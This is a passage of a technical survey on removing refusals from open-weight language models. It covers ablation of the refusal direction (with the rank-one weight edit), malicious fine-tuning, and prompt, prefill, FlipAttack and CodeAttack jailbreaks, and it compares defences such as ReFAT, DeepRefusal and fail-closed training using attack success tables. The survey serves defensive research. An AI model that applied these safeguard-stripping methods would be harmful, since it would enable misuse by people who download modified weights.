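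10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classified 411 of them (25 percent) as explicitly malicious, meaning developers built them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The number of these applications began to grow in mid-2025, before Heretic appeared. This growth coincided with that of Ollama, a service that makes models easy to download and run. Ease of access may therefore matter more to users than advances in removing refusals.

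The counts do not separate ablation from other methods. "Uncensored" here includes models that people fine-tuned to comply or merged with other models, and 21 percent of the originals had no information about the method. A language model did the classification, and no human checked its accuracy. The figures also count repositories rather than users or harms. Still, they make it hard to argue that weight editing is only a laboratory exercise. For an open-weight model, plausible-case testing should include attackers who can only download a model that someone else has already modified.

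### Ablation compared with fine-tuning

Ablation needs little compute or data. Young's search took a median of 18 minutes on one high-end graphics processor for direction-based methods and 81 minutes for ARA. It used 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts to find the edit, with no example answers. Fine-tuning usually needs answers to imitate or a way to score the model's own answers, and the amount of data and compute required depends heavily on the goal. Teaching a small model to stop refusing may take a few hundred examples, whereas improving its ability to do something dangerous can require specialist data and a lot of compute.

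In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) compared the side effects of the two approaches. To study the removal of refusals, they made one controlled change to a model, then separately measured its refusals, the quality of its work and its unsafe compliance. Their 60 prompts covered defensive security work the user was authorised to do, ordinary tasks, and ten misuse requests outside that authorisation. They tested three Qwen2.5 models from 2024, each with at most 3 billion parameters, and used LoRA for fine-tuning.

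| Change to the model | Refused security tasks | Security score | General score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 0.46 | 0.74 | 10% |
| Random direction removed | 11% | 0.47 | 0.76 | 10% |
| Refusal direction removed | 11% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 47% |
| Four refusal directions removed | 9% | 0.51 | 0.72 | 10% |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 13% |
| Fine-tuned to suppress refusals | 0% | 0.87 | 0.80 | 13% |

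Removing the refusal direction made the models much more willing to help with misuse but hardly any better at security work. Fine-tuning on 240 authorised security examples did nearly the opposite. This suggests that ablation removes refusals broadly, while the effect of fine-tuning depends on the training data. An attacker who fine-tuned on harmful answers would presumably get different results from those in the last two rows.

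The gain in security score may partly reflect the models learning what the scorer rewards, because the researchers generated training examples for the same kinds of task and scored most answers by matching them against a rubric. In a small test that ran the code, fine-tuned models repaired two of four programs, compared with one for the unmodified models. Models with four refusal directions removed also repaired two. The figures for unsafe compliance come from only ten requests per model, and the study ablated the directions at run time rather than editing the weights.

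The two approaches can also change a model's internals in different ways. The permanent edit subtracts r(rᵀW) from W. This is a rank-one change, so everything it adds or removes lies along a single direction. Fine-tuning makes whatever changes reduce the training error, and these need not involve the refusal direction. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong et al., 2024) provided early evidence of such differences by comparing two kinds of fine-tuning attack. Training on explicitly harmful examples strongly disrupted the model's recognition of harmful requests. Training the model to adopt an obedient identity did not disrupt recognition in this way, but both attacks disrupted the later steps of producing a refusal.

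A model that withstands ablation may therefore still be vulnerable to fine-tuning. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually matched or beat prompt attacks, which makes it a more cautious test than ablation. But it is slower and depends more on the tester's choice of data.

### Why a hosted customer can retrain but not ablate

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service supplies only training examples and cannot read the activations to find r or edit the matrices. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* because they too lacked this access.

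The restriction is on the customer's control rather than on the kinds of change that training can make. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to a weight matrix:

W' = W + BA

Setting B = −r and A = rᵀW gives exactly the ablated matrix, and Young's software stores its edits in this format. Training could therefore end up close to ablation, even though the customer never sees r. But many other values of B and A could also fit the examples. The provider would have to compare the model's activations before and after training to find out whether training removed the refusal direction.

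So ablating a hosted model doesn't realistically simulate what this customer does, though it might still approximate the result. A more direct test would fine-tune the model through the service on examples an attacker might upload, and would also include the provider's other defences. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that keeping the weights private lets a provider monitor and filter a model's inputs and outputs.

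### Building refusal in during pretraining

Because ablation is so easy on open-weight models, developers might try to make refusal depend on more than one direction from the start. Agnihotri and colleagues tested whether changes to pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, do this. They used versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose developers had changed the pretraining data. The changes included removing unsafe text, rewriting it as educational material, labeling harmful content, and adding dialogues in which a model refuses.

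The researchers gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after ablation. The pretraining variant with all four changes still refused most harmful prompts after ablation, and its refusals dropped less than those of any other variant. The variant with only filtered and rewritten text refused more harmful prompts than any other before ablation but answered many of them afterwards. Adding either labels or refusals to that variant made it more robust. Ablation also reduced refusals in Llama 3.3 and GLM-4, but not in Qwen3.

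They conclude that refusal training alone is fragile and that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the signal more widely. The experiment is better evidence for combining the data than for the claim about refusal training alone, because no pretraining variant changed only the refusals. It also did not measure how widely each model represents refusal.

The study may also have ablated a poorly chosen direction. By its description, the researchers subtracted each group's own average from its states and then looked for the direction of greatest variation, instead of subtracting the average harmless state from the average harmful one. If they did exactly this, they removed the difference between the two averages before searching, so the direction they found would reflect variation within each group and might have little to do with refusal. The edit did suppress refusals on several models,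 but a model that survived it might still fail under an edit that targeted refusal more accurately.

### What removing refusal cannot supply

Ablation can stop a model from refusing a question, but it cannot add knowledge the model lacks. A developer can therefore limit the attack by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model instead of making refusal harder to remove.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of keywords to find documents about hazardous biology. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two of the keywords, about 8 to 9 percent of the data. A weaker version used a classifier to restore some harmless documents in the last stage of training. Filtering had no noticeable effect on the models' unrelated abilities.

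The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology for 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. The models still knew much less about the subject than a model trained on unfiltered data. Earlier defences, applied after pretraining, typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful content.

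Optimised changes to the activations at several layers made the filtered models do surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. But the same attack failed when the researchers hid the list of choices and compared the probabilities the models gave to each answer on its own. They suspect that the attack taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than restoring knowledge. This is plausible because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test. An attack on activations can therefore seem to recover a dangerous ability that the model does not have.

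Filtered models could still find an answer in a passage supplied in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. An attacker with the weights can do both, for instance by fine-tuning the model and connecting it to a search tool. The researchers point out that the model may add little here, since the attacker could read the same documents directly. It might still help an attacker who needs the documents explained or combined.

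These were base models without refusal training, so the experiments did not test refusal ablation. They are still relevant because ablation adds no information to a model. If a filtered model still lacks the knowledge after fine-tuning on relevant text, deleting its refusal direction is very unlikely to provide it. But the evidence covers factual questions about biology in fairly small models, and a larger model might infer some of the missing facts from related knowledge.

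### Fine-tuning for the worst case

OpenAI used fine-tuning to estimate the worst case before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do substantial further training.

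They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests held up. Reblitz-Richardson tested ablation on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, where the most effective direction that left the text coherent overturned only 4 percent of refusals. The models differ in size, but someone relying on the ablation result could conclude that gpt-oss's refusals are hard to remove, when a well-funded attacker could remove almost all of them.

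The researchers then tried to improve the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. The released model scored zero on one set of long written questions because it refused to answer, while the trained model scored higher than human experts. The trained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though it had been trained on that task.

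Overall, the trained model was weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model from 2025, on OpenAI's own tests and about equal to it on four external biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the model had not reached OpenAI's "High" capability level in either area. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

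Ablation shows whether an attacker can get the model to use the abilities it already has, while malicious fine-tuning also estimates how far the attacker could improve them. For a decision about releasing weights, malicious fine-tuning is therefore closer to a worst-case test. It also gives a developer a reason to release a model whose refusals are easy to remove, if the model's abilities are limited or other open models already offer them.

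The estimate depends on how hard the developer tries. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's best internal training methods, which were probably better than what most attackers had in 2025. But attackers' methods improve after a release, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. The researchers also fine-tuned only gpt-oss, not the open models they compared it with. They acknowledge that this underestimates what attackers could do with those other models, which would make the added risk from gpt-oss look larger than it was.

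Light filtering of pretraining data does not seem to be enough to limit a determined attacker. OpenAI had roughly halved some biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining, yet the model performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general abilities and had no such reduction. O'Brien and colleagues removed the relevant documents much more thoroughly and saw a large effect. Neither group tested the other's model, so the difference might also come from model size or from the tests. Still, a developer who relies on missing knowledge as a safeguard needs to check by fine-tuning that the knowledge is actually missing.

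## Training a model to refuse while its refusal direction is removed

Developers can also try to make refusal harder to remove. They delete the refusal direction during training and train the model to refuse anyway, mainly in the hope of protecting it against adversarial prompts. This can work even if no prompt can reproduce the effect of deleting the direction, as long as training the model to refuse under those conditions also makes it refuse when people attack it with text.

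### Why developers train on internal edits

Ordinary adversarial training searches for prompts that break a model and then trains the model to refuse them. The search is slow. Yu and colleagues count about 2,566 forward passes per weight update for R2D2, which trains models against GCG prompts, compared with one for ordinary fine-tuning. The search also finds only the kinds of attack its designers had in mind, and a model trained on those can still fail on others.

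In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) attacked a model's hidden layers instead. These layers represent concepts more compactly and abstractly than text does, so the researchers hoped to trigger failures that a search through text would miss. They credit the approach to Christiano's 2019 idea of pseudo-inputs, which Evan Hubinger developed into relaxed adversarial training that same year. "Relaxed" means that the adversary is allowed to use situations that no real input produces.

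Casper and colleagues' threat model excludes attackers who can access the activations. They accept that real inputs may be unable to produce some of the states they train on, but they see this as an advantage, because an adversary with more freedom might expose failures that developers have not found.

### The min-max objective

Let f be the part of the network before a chosen layer and g the part after it. Latent adversarial training solves

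min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ is the model's weights, xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ is the desired output, and the loss L is high when the model gives that output a low probability. An optimiser first searches for the change δᵢ that raises the loss most. The developer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss with that change in place, and repeats both steps on new examples.

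The limit ε determines which activations the model trains on. In the two-dimensional example, a harmful request sits at (4, 3) and resetting its refusal component moves it to (1, 3), a distance of 3. With ε = 2, the optimiser can push the request no further than (2, 3) in that direction, so the model never trains on the ablated state. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret and that they know of no principled way to choose it. They also clip every activation to the range seen in the current batch, to keep the optimiser out of irrelevant regions. Even when each value is within that range, the combination may still be one that no prompt produces.

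Their evidence on text generation was mixed. They planted eight trojans in Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model. Each trojan was a trigger that set off a fixed nonsensical output. They then trained the model on 10,000 good examples without the triggers. Compared with perturbing the token embeddings, latent adversarial training removed trojans better on one dataset and worse on the other, and some settings made a trojan more entrenched. They did not test jailbreaks.

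Casper and colleagues' optimiser made the desired output less likely without targeting any particular bad output. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) introduced a targeted version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Their optimiser searches for the change that makes a specific harmful answer most likely, and the developer trains the model to refuse despite that change. Most later comparisons use this version.

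### How ReFAT works

Yu and colleagues replaced the search with refusal ablation, which needs no optimiser. Their training data consisted of 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, 5,000 harmless conversations, and 150 harmless requests that sound harmful. Training goes as follows:

1. Every four updates, run the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, and compute the difference between their average states at each layer.
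2. Take a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones.
3. With probability 0.5, remove the refusal direction from the states of the harmful requests, in roughly the last three quarters of the layers.
4. Update the weights to make the refusals and the helpful answers more likely.

If p is the probability of ablation, the loss averaged over the examples is

loss = −p log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

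The first term trains the model to refuse without the removed direction. The second preserves refusal in the unedited model, which people will use. The third discourages the model from refusing everything.

The direction has to be recomputed because training changes the model's internal states. Resetting to the harmless average slowed training and brought little benefit, so Yu and colleagues left it out. They included it when they later used ablation to attack the trained models.

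The example shows why this training might make a model refuse too much. Zeroing the first coordinate moves a harmful request from (4, 3) to (0, 3), so the model has to base its refusal on the second. If the second coordinate mainly represents the topic, the model may learn to refuse harmless requests about the same topic. A real residual stream has thousands of other directions, and some may separate harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately.

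### Is ablation close to the worst perturbation?

Yu and colleagues justify skipping the search by arguing that ablation approximates the worst perturbation an optimiser could find. They scored each perturbation δ by how strongly the model still preferred refusing:

z(δ) = log [P(refusal | h + δ) / P(compliance | h + δ)]

This version of the score follows their verbal description because their printed formula divides one logarithm by the other, which would make the score rise as refusal became less likely. They used the score to rank the refusal direction against the 99 random vectors, all of length 1.

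A short calculation shows how little the ranking reveals about the worst case. For a small perturbation,

z(δ) ≈ z(0) + ∇z·δ

where the gradient ∇z points in the direction that raises the score fastest. The most damaging vector of length 1 points the opposite way and lowers the score by ‖∇z‖. Any other vector of length 1 achieves a fraction of that damage equal to its cosine similarity with this worst vector.

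Llama-3 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector's cosine similarity with the most damaging direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The closest of 99 random vectors typically reaches about 0.04. A refusal direction with a similarity of 0.05 would usually do more damage than any of them, but only a twentieth of the damage an optimiser could do. The refusal direction may be much more damaging than that, but the test cannot show it.

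The test also differs from ReFAT's training. Ablation can move a state much further than 1 unit. ReFAT also removes directions from layer 8 onwards in Llama's 32 layers, but only directions from the last few layers ranked near the top in the test. A better test would compare ablation with a gradient search allowed to make changes of the same size.

### ReFAT's results on Llama-3 8B

The middle columns of this table show the share of requests for which each attack obtained a harmful answer, averaged over three automatic judges. The prompt attacks are GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and the human-written templates.

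| Training | Average of four prompt attacks | Refusal ablation | Forward / backward passes per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 53.3% | None |
| Refusals only | 16.5% | 50.8% | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 (GCG prompts) | 12.4% | 43.9% | 2,566 / 6 |
| Embedding perturbations | 9.2% | 36.5% | 11 / 11 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.0% | 45.0% | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 7.8% | 10.4% | 1.5 / 1 |

ReFAT beats latent adversarial training by 34.6 percentage points under ablation but by only 1.2 points under prompt attacks. The larger gap under ablation is unsurprising, because ReFAT trains the model on almost the same edit that the ablation test applies. A developer who relied on the ablation results would greatly overestimate how much safer ReFAT makes a model that people can reach only through text.

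Even ReFAT's 1.2-point lead depends on the PAIR attack, which succeeded on 11.5 percent of requests against ReFAT and 20.7 percent against latent adversarial training. The other three attacks succeeded slightly less often against latent adversarial training, averaging 5.1 percent compared with 6.6 percent against ReFAT. The comparison is also uncontrolled, because Yu and colleagues used the latent adversarial training model released by Sheshadri and colleagues instead of training one on their own data. Other teams have since obtained conflicting ablation results for that method.

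The "refusals only" row is a fairer comparison, because that model had the same training data as ReFAT but no ablation. Adding ablation during training cut the average success rate of prompt attacks from 16.5 to 7.8 percent. The rate also fell from 42 to 18 percent on Mistral 7B and from 26 to 9 percent on Gemma 7B. This is good evidence that training on ablated states helps a model resist real prompt attacks, whether or not any prompt can produce those states.

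ReFAT's clearest advantage over latent adversarial training is that it takes less computation, with 2.5 passes through the model per update instead of 22. It also seemed to do little harm to Llama's usefulness. Llama's MT-Bench score fell from 7.24 to 6.98 with ReFAT and to 6.54 with latent adversarial training. After ReFAT, the model complied with 97.6 percent of test requests from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 97.2 percent before training.

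The trained model's answers under ablation suggest that it learned to refuse without relying on the refusal direction. When ablated, the original Llama tends to open in a chatty, friendly tone and then give harmful instructions. Ablation also makes the ReFAT model open in much the same tone, but it then declines.

### DeepRefusal and the limits of practising on ablation

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a successor called DeepRefusal. They compute one refusal direction before training and keep it fixed. During training they remove it at random:

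h' = h − Q M r(r·h)

Q is set to 1 or 0 with equal probability for each layer, and M is set the same way for each token within the layer, so the direction is missing at about a quarter of the layer and token positions. Because it remains at the other positions, the model can learn to rebuild its refusal after losing it partway through. DeepRefusal also gives the model the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, as in a prefill attack, and trains it to refuse from there.

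Xie and colleagues tested the two components separately on Llama-3 8B. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Added to refusal training | GCG | CodeAttack | Prefill | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0 | 58.8 | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Harmful openings | 50.0 | 46.7 | 3.0 | 77.7 |
| Random ablation | 50.0 | 5.2 | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The model trained with random ablation alone withstood every ablation attack, but GCG still succeeded on half the requests and prefilling on 84 percent. Someone who tested the model only with ablation would have judged it safe. The prefill result fits Kwon's finding that prefill attacks rely mainly on a model's tendency to continue text. Training with random ablation sharply reduced the success of CodeAttack, but hardly helped against GCG, the other prompt attack. The experiment does not show why GCG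 fails only when training includes both ingredients.

Xie and colleagues also tested a variant that recomputes the direction during training, as ReFAT does, and it had nearly the opposite weakness. Ablation still succeeded on 75.8 percent of requests, but GCG succeeded on only 14 percent and CodeAttack on 7.5 percent. They report that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. The 75.8 percent figure conflicts with the 10.4 percent that Yu and colleagues report for ReFAT under ablation. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, also tried to reproduce ReFAT, which has no official code, but could not do so reliably. ReFAT's figures therefore warrant more caution than those of methods that other teams can run.

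Changing the probability of ablation shows how robustness develops and what its drawbacks are. Here the last column gives the share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Probability | GCG | CodeAttack | Ablation | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 46.7% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 34.0% | 14.0% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 22.0% | 0.8% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
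| 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At an ablation probability of 0.3 during training, the model was much more resistant to both prompt attacks but hardly any more resistant to ablation. A developer who measured progress by resistance to ablation would have concluded that the training was not working. Above 0.5, raising the probability added almost no protection and made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

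DeepRefusal's results also varied between models. On Llama-2 7B, ablation still succeeded on 36.9 percent of requests, although no prompt attack succeeded on more than 6 percent. On Mistral 7B, CodeAttack succeeded on 73.5 percent, while ablating a direction taken from another version of the model succeeded on none. On Llama-3 8B, DeepRefusal lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.94 and accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75.4 to 72.4 percent. Ordinary refusal training alone lowered the MT-Bench score to 6.27, so it accounts for much of the decline.

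### Training several refusal pathways

Coalson and Hong argue that ReFAT and DeepRefusal protect an existing refusal mechanism, but that a model needs several. They borrow the term "fail-closed" from security engineering, where it describes a system that denies access when part of it breaks. Most chat models fail open, because removing one direction is enough to make them comply.

Their method trains a model in up to ten rounds. Each round finds a new direction that controls refusal, removes it together with all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse without them. If the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions found so far, the edit is

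h' = h − QQᵀh

Suppose the first two directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a harmful request is represented as (4, 3, 2). The first round removes one direction and leaves (0, 3, 2). The second removes both and leaves (0, 0, 2), so the model has to detect harm from the third coordinate alone. On harmless requests, training keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's.

Six prompt attacks succeeded against fail-closed models on an average of 1.6 percent of requests, compared with 2.1 percent for latent adversarial training, 3.3 percent for DeepRefusal and 11.1 percent for refusal training that included harmful openings. These averages cover five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, most from 2024 or earlier. The gap between the fail-closed models and latent adversarial training is small enough to be due to chance. The difference in usefulness is larger. The fail-closed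 models complied with 88.5 percent of harmless requests, and the latent adversarial training models complied with 77.6 percent.

The researchers also checked whether the directions were independent. Removing all ten from the trained Llama-3 8B raised the attack success rate only from 0 to 1 percent. When they trained a model by removing just the newest direction in each round, removing all ten raised the rate to 97 percent. So the model learns redundant ways to refuse only if training removes all the earlier directions at once.

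"Ten pathways" would overstate the result, though, because only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful requests. Removing a newly optimised direction also got past the trained Llama's refusals on 17 percent of requests, far more than removing all ten directions used in training. An attacker with the weights can run a new search, so the 17 percent figure is more relevant for an open-weight model.

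The protection from Coalson and Hong's method carries over to prompt attacks better than DeepRefusal's on average, with exceptions. On Gemma 2 9B, ablation never succeeded, but FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reversing its word order, succeeded on 21.5 percent of requests. On Llama-3 8B, prefilling succeeded on at least 83.5 percent. The training did not include harmful openings, so the prefilling result resembles that of DeepRefusal with random ablation alone.

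FlipAttack can work through the refusal direction. On a Gemma 2 9B model whose refusal training included harmful openings, Coalson and Hong found that FlipAttack suppressed activity along the direction by 96.4 percent. Restoring the direction cut the attack's success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80 percent. Yu and colleagues stopped earlier attacks the same way. These results help explain why training a model with its refusal direction removed can protect it against prompt-based attacks.

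Coalson and Hong also tried a newer model, Granite 4.1 8B. Their fail-closed training cut the average success rate of prompt attacks from 46.0 to 1.9 percent, and DeepRefusal cut it to 0.7 percent. But the DeepRefusal model complied with only 38 percent of the harmless requests in XSTest, while the fail-closed model complied with all of them.

Each update requires about two forward and two backward passes, compared with 11 of each for latent adversarial training. This per-update figure understates the total compute because the training runs for ten rounds. The researchers estimate that fewer rounds, less data and LoRA could together reduce the compute by a factor of about eight.

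### Do internal attacks cover enough kinds of behaviour?

In October 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues argued in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that all these methods expose a model to too few kinds of failure. Targeted latent adversarial training pushes the model towards a fixed harmful answer, and ablation tends to make it simply comply. Real jailbreaks can also make a model answer in character, in code or in another language.

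Their alternative looks for many internal changes at once, without specifying what the model should say. It adds each of 64 vectors to the states at layer 10 and measures the average shift that results at layer 20. If c₁ to c₆₄ are those shifts and C is the matrix with the shifts as its columns, the optimiser maximises

‖C‖* = σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₆₄

The σ values are the singular values of C, which measure how far the shifts extend along perpendicular directions. If two vectors each cause a shift of length 3, the σ values sum to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, when the shifts point the same way, and to 3 + 3 = 6 when they are at right angles. The objective therefore rewards shifts that are large and point in different directions.

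Large shifts away from a refusal are often harmful answers, even though this objective doesn't measure harm. In one run, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17 percent with random vectors to about 70 percent after a few steps. Different vectors produced role-play, code, other languages and direct compliance. The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all the vectors and to answer harmless ones as before.

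This table shows harmfulness scores, from 0 to 100, averaged over seven prompt attacks. The last column shows how often Llama-3 8B refused harmless requests from OR-Bench, a set of requests close to the boundary of what a model should decline.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Harmless requests refused (Llama-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 15.7 | 50.8 | 10.0% |
| Targeted latent adversarial training | 10.2 | 6.6 | 12.7 | 38.4% |
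| ReFAT | 8.9 | 7.2 | 12.1 | 29.9% |
| DeepRefusal | 9.0 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 32.3% |
| Target-free | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 19.5% |

The three older methods are within 1.3 points of one another on every model, so whether training uses an optimised perturbation or refusal ablation seems to matter little against prompts. The target-free method's largest gain was on CodeChameleon, an attack that hides requests in code. On Llama-3 8B, the older methods cut its score only from 22.3 to about 19, while target-free training cut it to 8.3. In Xie and colleagues' tests on the same model, DeepRefusal almost eliminated successful CodeAttack attempts, so training that protects against one code-based attack may not protect against another.

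Chen, Wang and colleagues also found that ReFAT roughly tripled Llama's refusals of harmless requests, whereas Yu and colleagues found no increase. The two teams used different benchmarks and training data, and may have implemented ReFAT differently. A developer would need to measure over-refusal on the kinds of borderline requests its own users make.

Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute their method's success to the diversity of the vectors. In a further experiment on Qwen, training on the 64 most dissimilar vectors worked as well as training on all 512, and both worked better than training on a single targeted vector. This suggests that the method doesn't need a large number of vectors. But they didn't train on 64 similar vectors, so the improvement over a single vector could come from diversity or from using more than one.

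On Qwen, strengthening the vectors added during training made the model more robust up to a point, after which robustness declined slightly and over-refusal rose. The researchers attribute both problems to pushing the model into states too far from its normal ones. They acknowledge that adding fixed vectors moves each state only along straight lines, while real jailbreaks probably change the states in more complicated ways. They did not attack their trained models with refusal ablation, so their results don't show whether training against a wider range of internal attacks also protects against someone who edits the weights.

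## How the ranking of defences changes with the attack

Published results for latent adversarial training vary widely. Mishra and colleagues attacked a Llama-3 8B model trained this way, using 572 harmful requests. Forcing the model's reply to begin with the word "Here" succeeded on none of them, while steering against the refusal direction succeeded on 91 percent. Yu and colleagues used refusal ablation on what appears to be the same released model and reported a success rate of 45.0 percent.

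Two other teams trained their own versions. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that refused every request after ablation, even harmless ones. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) found that ablation worked at least as well on the team's trained Llama-2 7B as on the original chat model.

| Study | Model | Attack | With latent training | Without it |
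|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | Forced opening | 0% | 93% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | Steering | 91% | 99% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | Ablation | 45% | 53% |
| Abbas and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | Ablation | 83% | 80% |
| Brugere and colleagues | Llama-3.2 1B | Ablation | 0.003 | 0.452 |
| Brugere and colleagues | Qwen3 14B | Ablation | 0.813 | 0.647 |

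The percentages are attack success rates, and the last two rows give harm scores from 0 to 1.

### The judge and the model

The two studies report that the attack succeeded against latent-trained Llama-3 91 and 45 percent of the time. They differ by the same 46 points on Llama-3 without latent training, so they agree that latent training lowered the attack's success rate by about 8 points.

Much of the gap probably comes from how each team defined success. Mishra and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, while Yu and colleagues averaged scores from three automatic judges that checked for harmful answers. Under the phrase list, Llama-3.1 8B appeared to answer 39.7 percent of requests without any attack, far above the 1.9 percent that Wang, Wang and colleagues found for English requests. The teams also used different attacks, one subtracting a fixed vector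 and the other resetting the refusal component.

Brugere and colleagues compared a phrase list with a language-model judge on replies to 500 harmful requests. For one defended model, the phrase list counted 98 percent of replies as compliance and the judge counted 63 percent. Most of the disputed replies were evasions, in which the model claimed not to understand the question. When the researchers followed up on 163 of these, none led to a harmful answer. A phrase list can therefore make a defence look weaker than it is. But a refusal judge can also make a defence look stronger than it is. On another defended model, the judge labelled 37 replies as refusals although they gave harmful help.

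The choice of model matters. Brugere and colleagues used the same training program and harm classifier throughout, but harm scores under ablation after latent training ranged from 0.003 on Llama-3.2 1B to 0.813 on Qwen3 14B. The low score is misleading, because the Llama model refused about 87 percent of harmless requests before any attack.

### How the attacker estimates the direction

Ablation results also depend on which direction the attacker removes. Abbas and colleagues computed refusal directions from three versions of Llama-2 7B and tested them across the versions. This table shows how often each version still refused when given 520 harmful requests.

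| Model attacked | Its own direction | Original chat model's direction | Latently trained model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Trained on embedding perturbations | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Trained on latent perturbations | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The latently trained model refused least often when each model's own refusal direction was removed, but most often when the same direction was removed from all three. Several of the differences in refusal rate are within the margin of error, including the one between 16.9 and 20.4 percent. The evidence that latent training makes a model more vulnerable to the removal of its own direction is therefore clear only in comparison with the model trained on embedding perturbations.

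A more reliable result is that the latently trained model's direction is effective. Abbas and colleagues found that two directions accounted for about 74 percent of the variation in the differences between this model's states on harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54 percent in the original model. They suggest that latent training concentrates refusal, which gives an attacker a cleaner estimate of the direction to remove. An attacker could also use a direction from another version of the model. When each model is attacked with whichever direction lowers its refusal rate most, the latently trained model does slightly better than the other two. The study used the untargeted form of latent training, so its results may not apply to the targeted form that the other teams tested.

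The attacker's search budget also has a large effect. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as broken if any variant produced a harmful answer. On one defended Llama-3.1 8B, a single variant chosen at random succeeded on 4 percent of requests, 20 random variants together on 39 percent, and all 96 on 73 percent. A single variant chosen for its performance on separate requests reached 58 percent, so most of the benefit came from finding a good edit rather than making many attempts.

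### Is a forced opening a prompt attack?

Mishra and colleagues call their "Here" attack a black-box attack, meaning one that needs no access to the model's internals. It does not change the weights, and it affects the activations only through text the model reads. By that standard it belongs with prompt attacks, and the states it produces are prompt-reachable.

Forcing the opening words of a model's reply is a prefill attack, which requires the weights or an interface that accepts a partly written reply. Its results are best reported separately, because most people can write only in the user's turn and a provider can block prefilling without making the model more robust.

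Resistance to a forced opening is also weak evidence of resistance to other text attacks. Yu and colleagues' prompt attacks still succeeded on an average of 9.0 percent of requests to the latently trained Llama-3.

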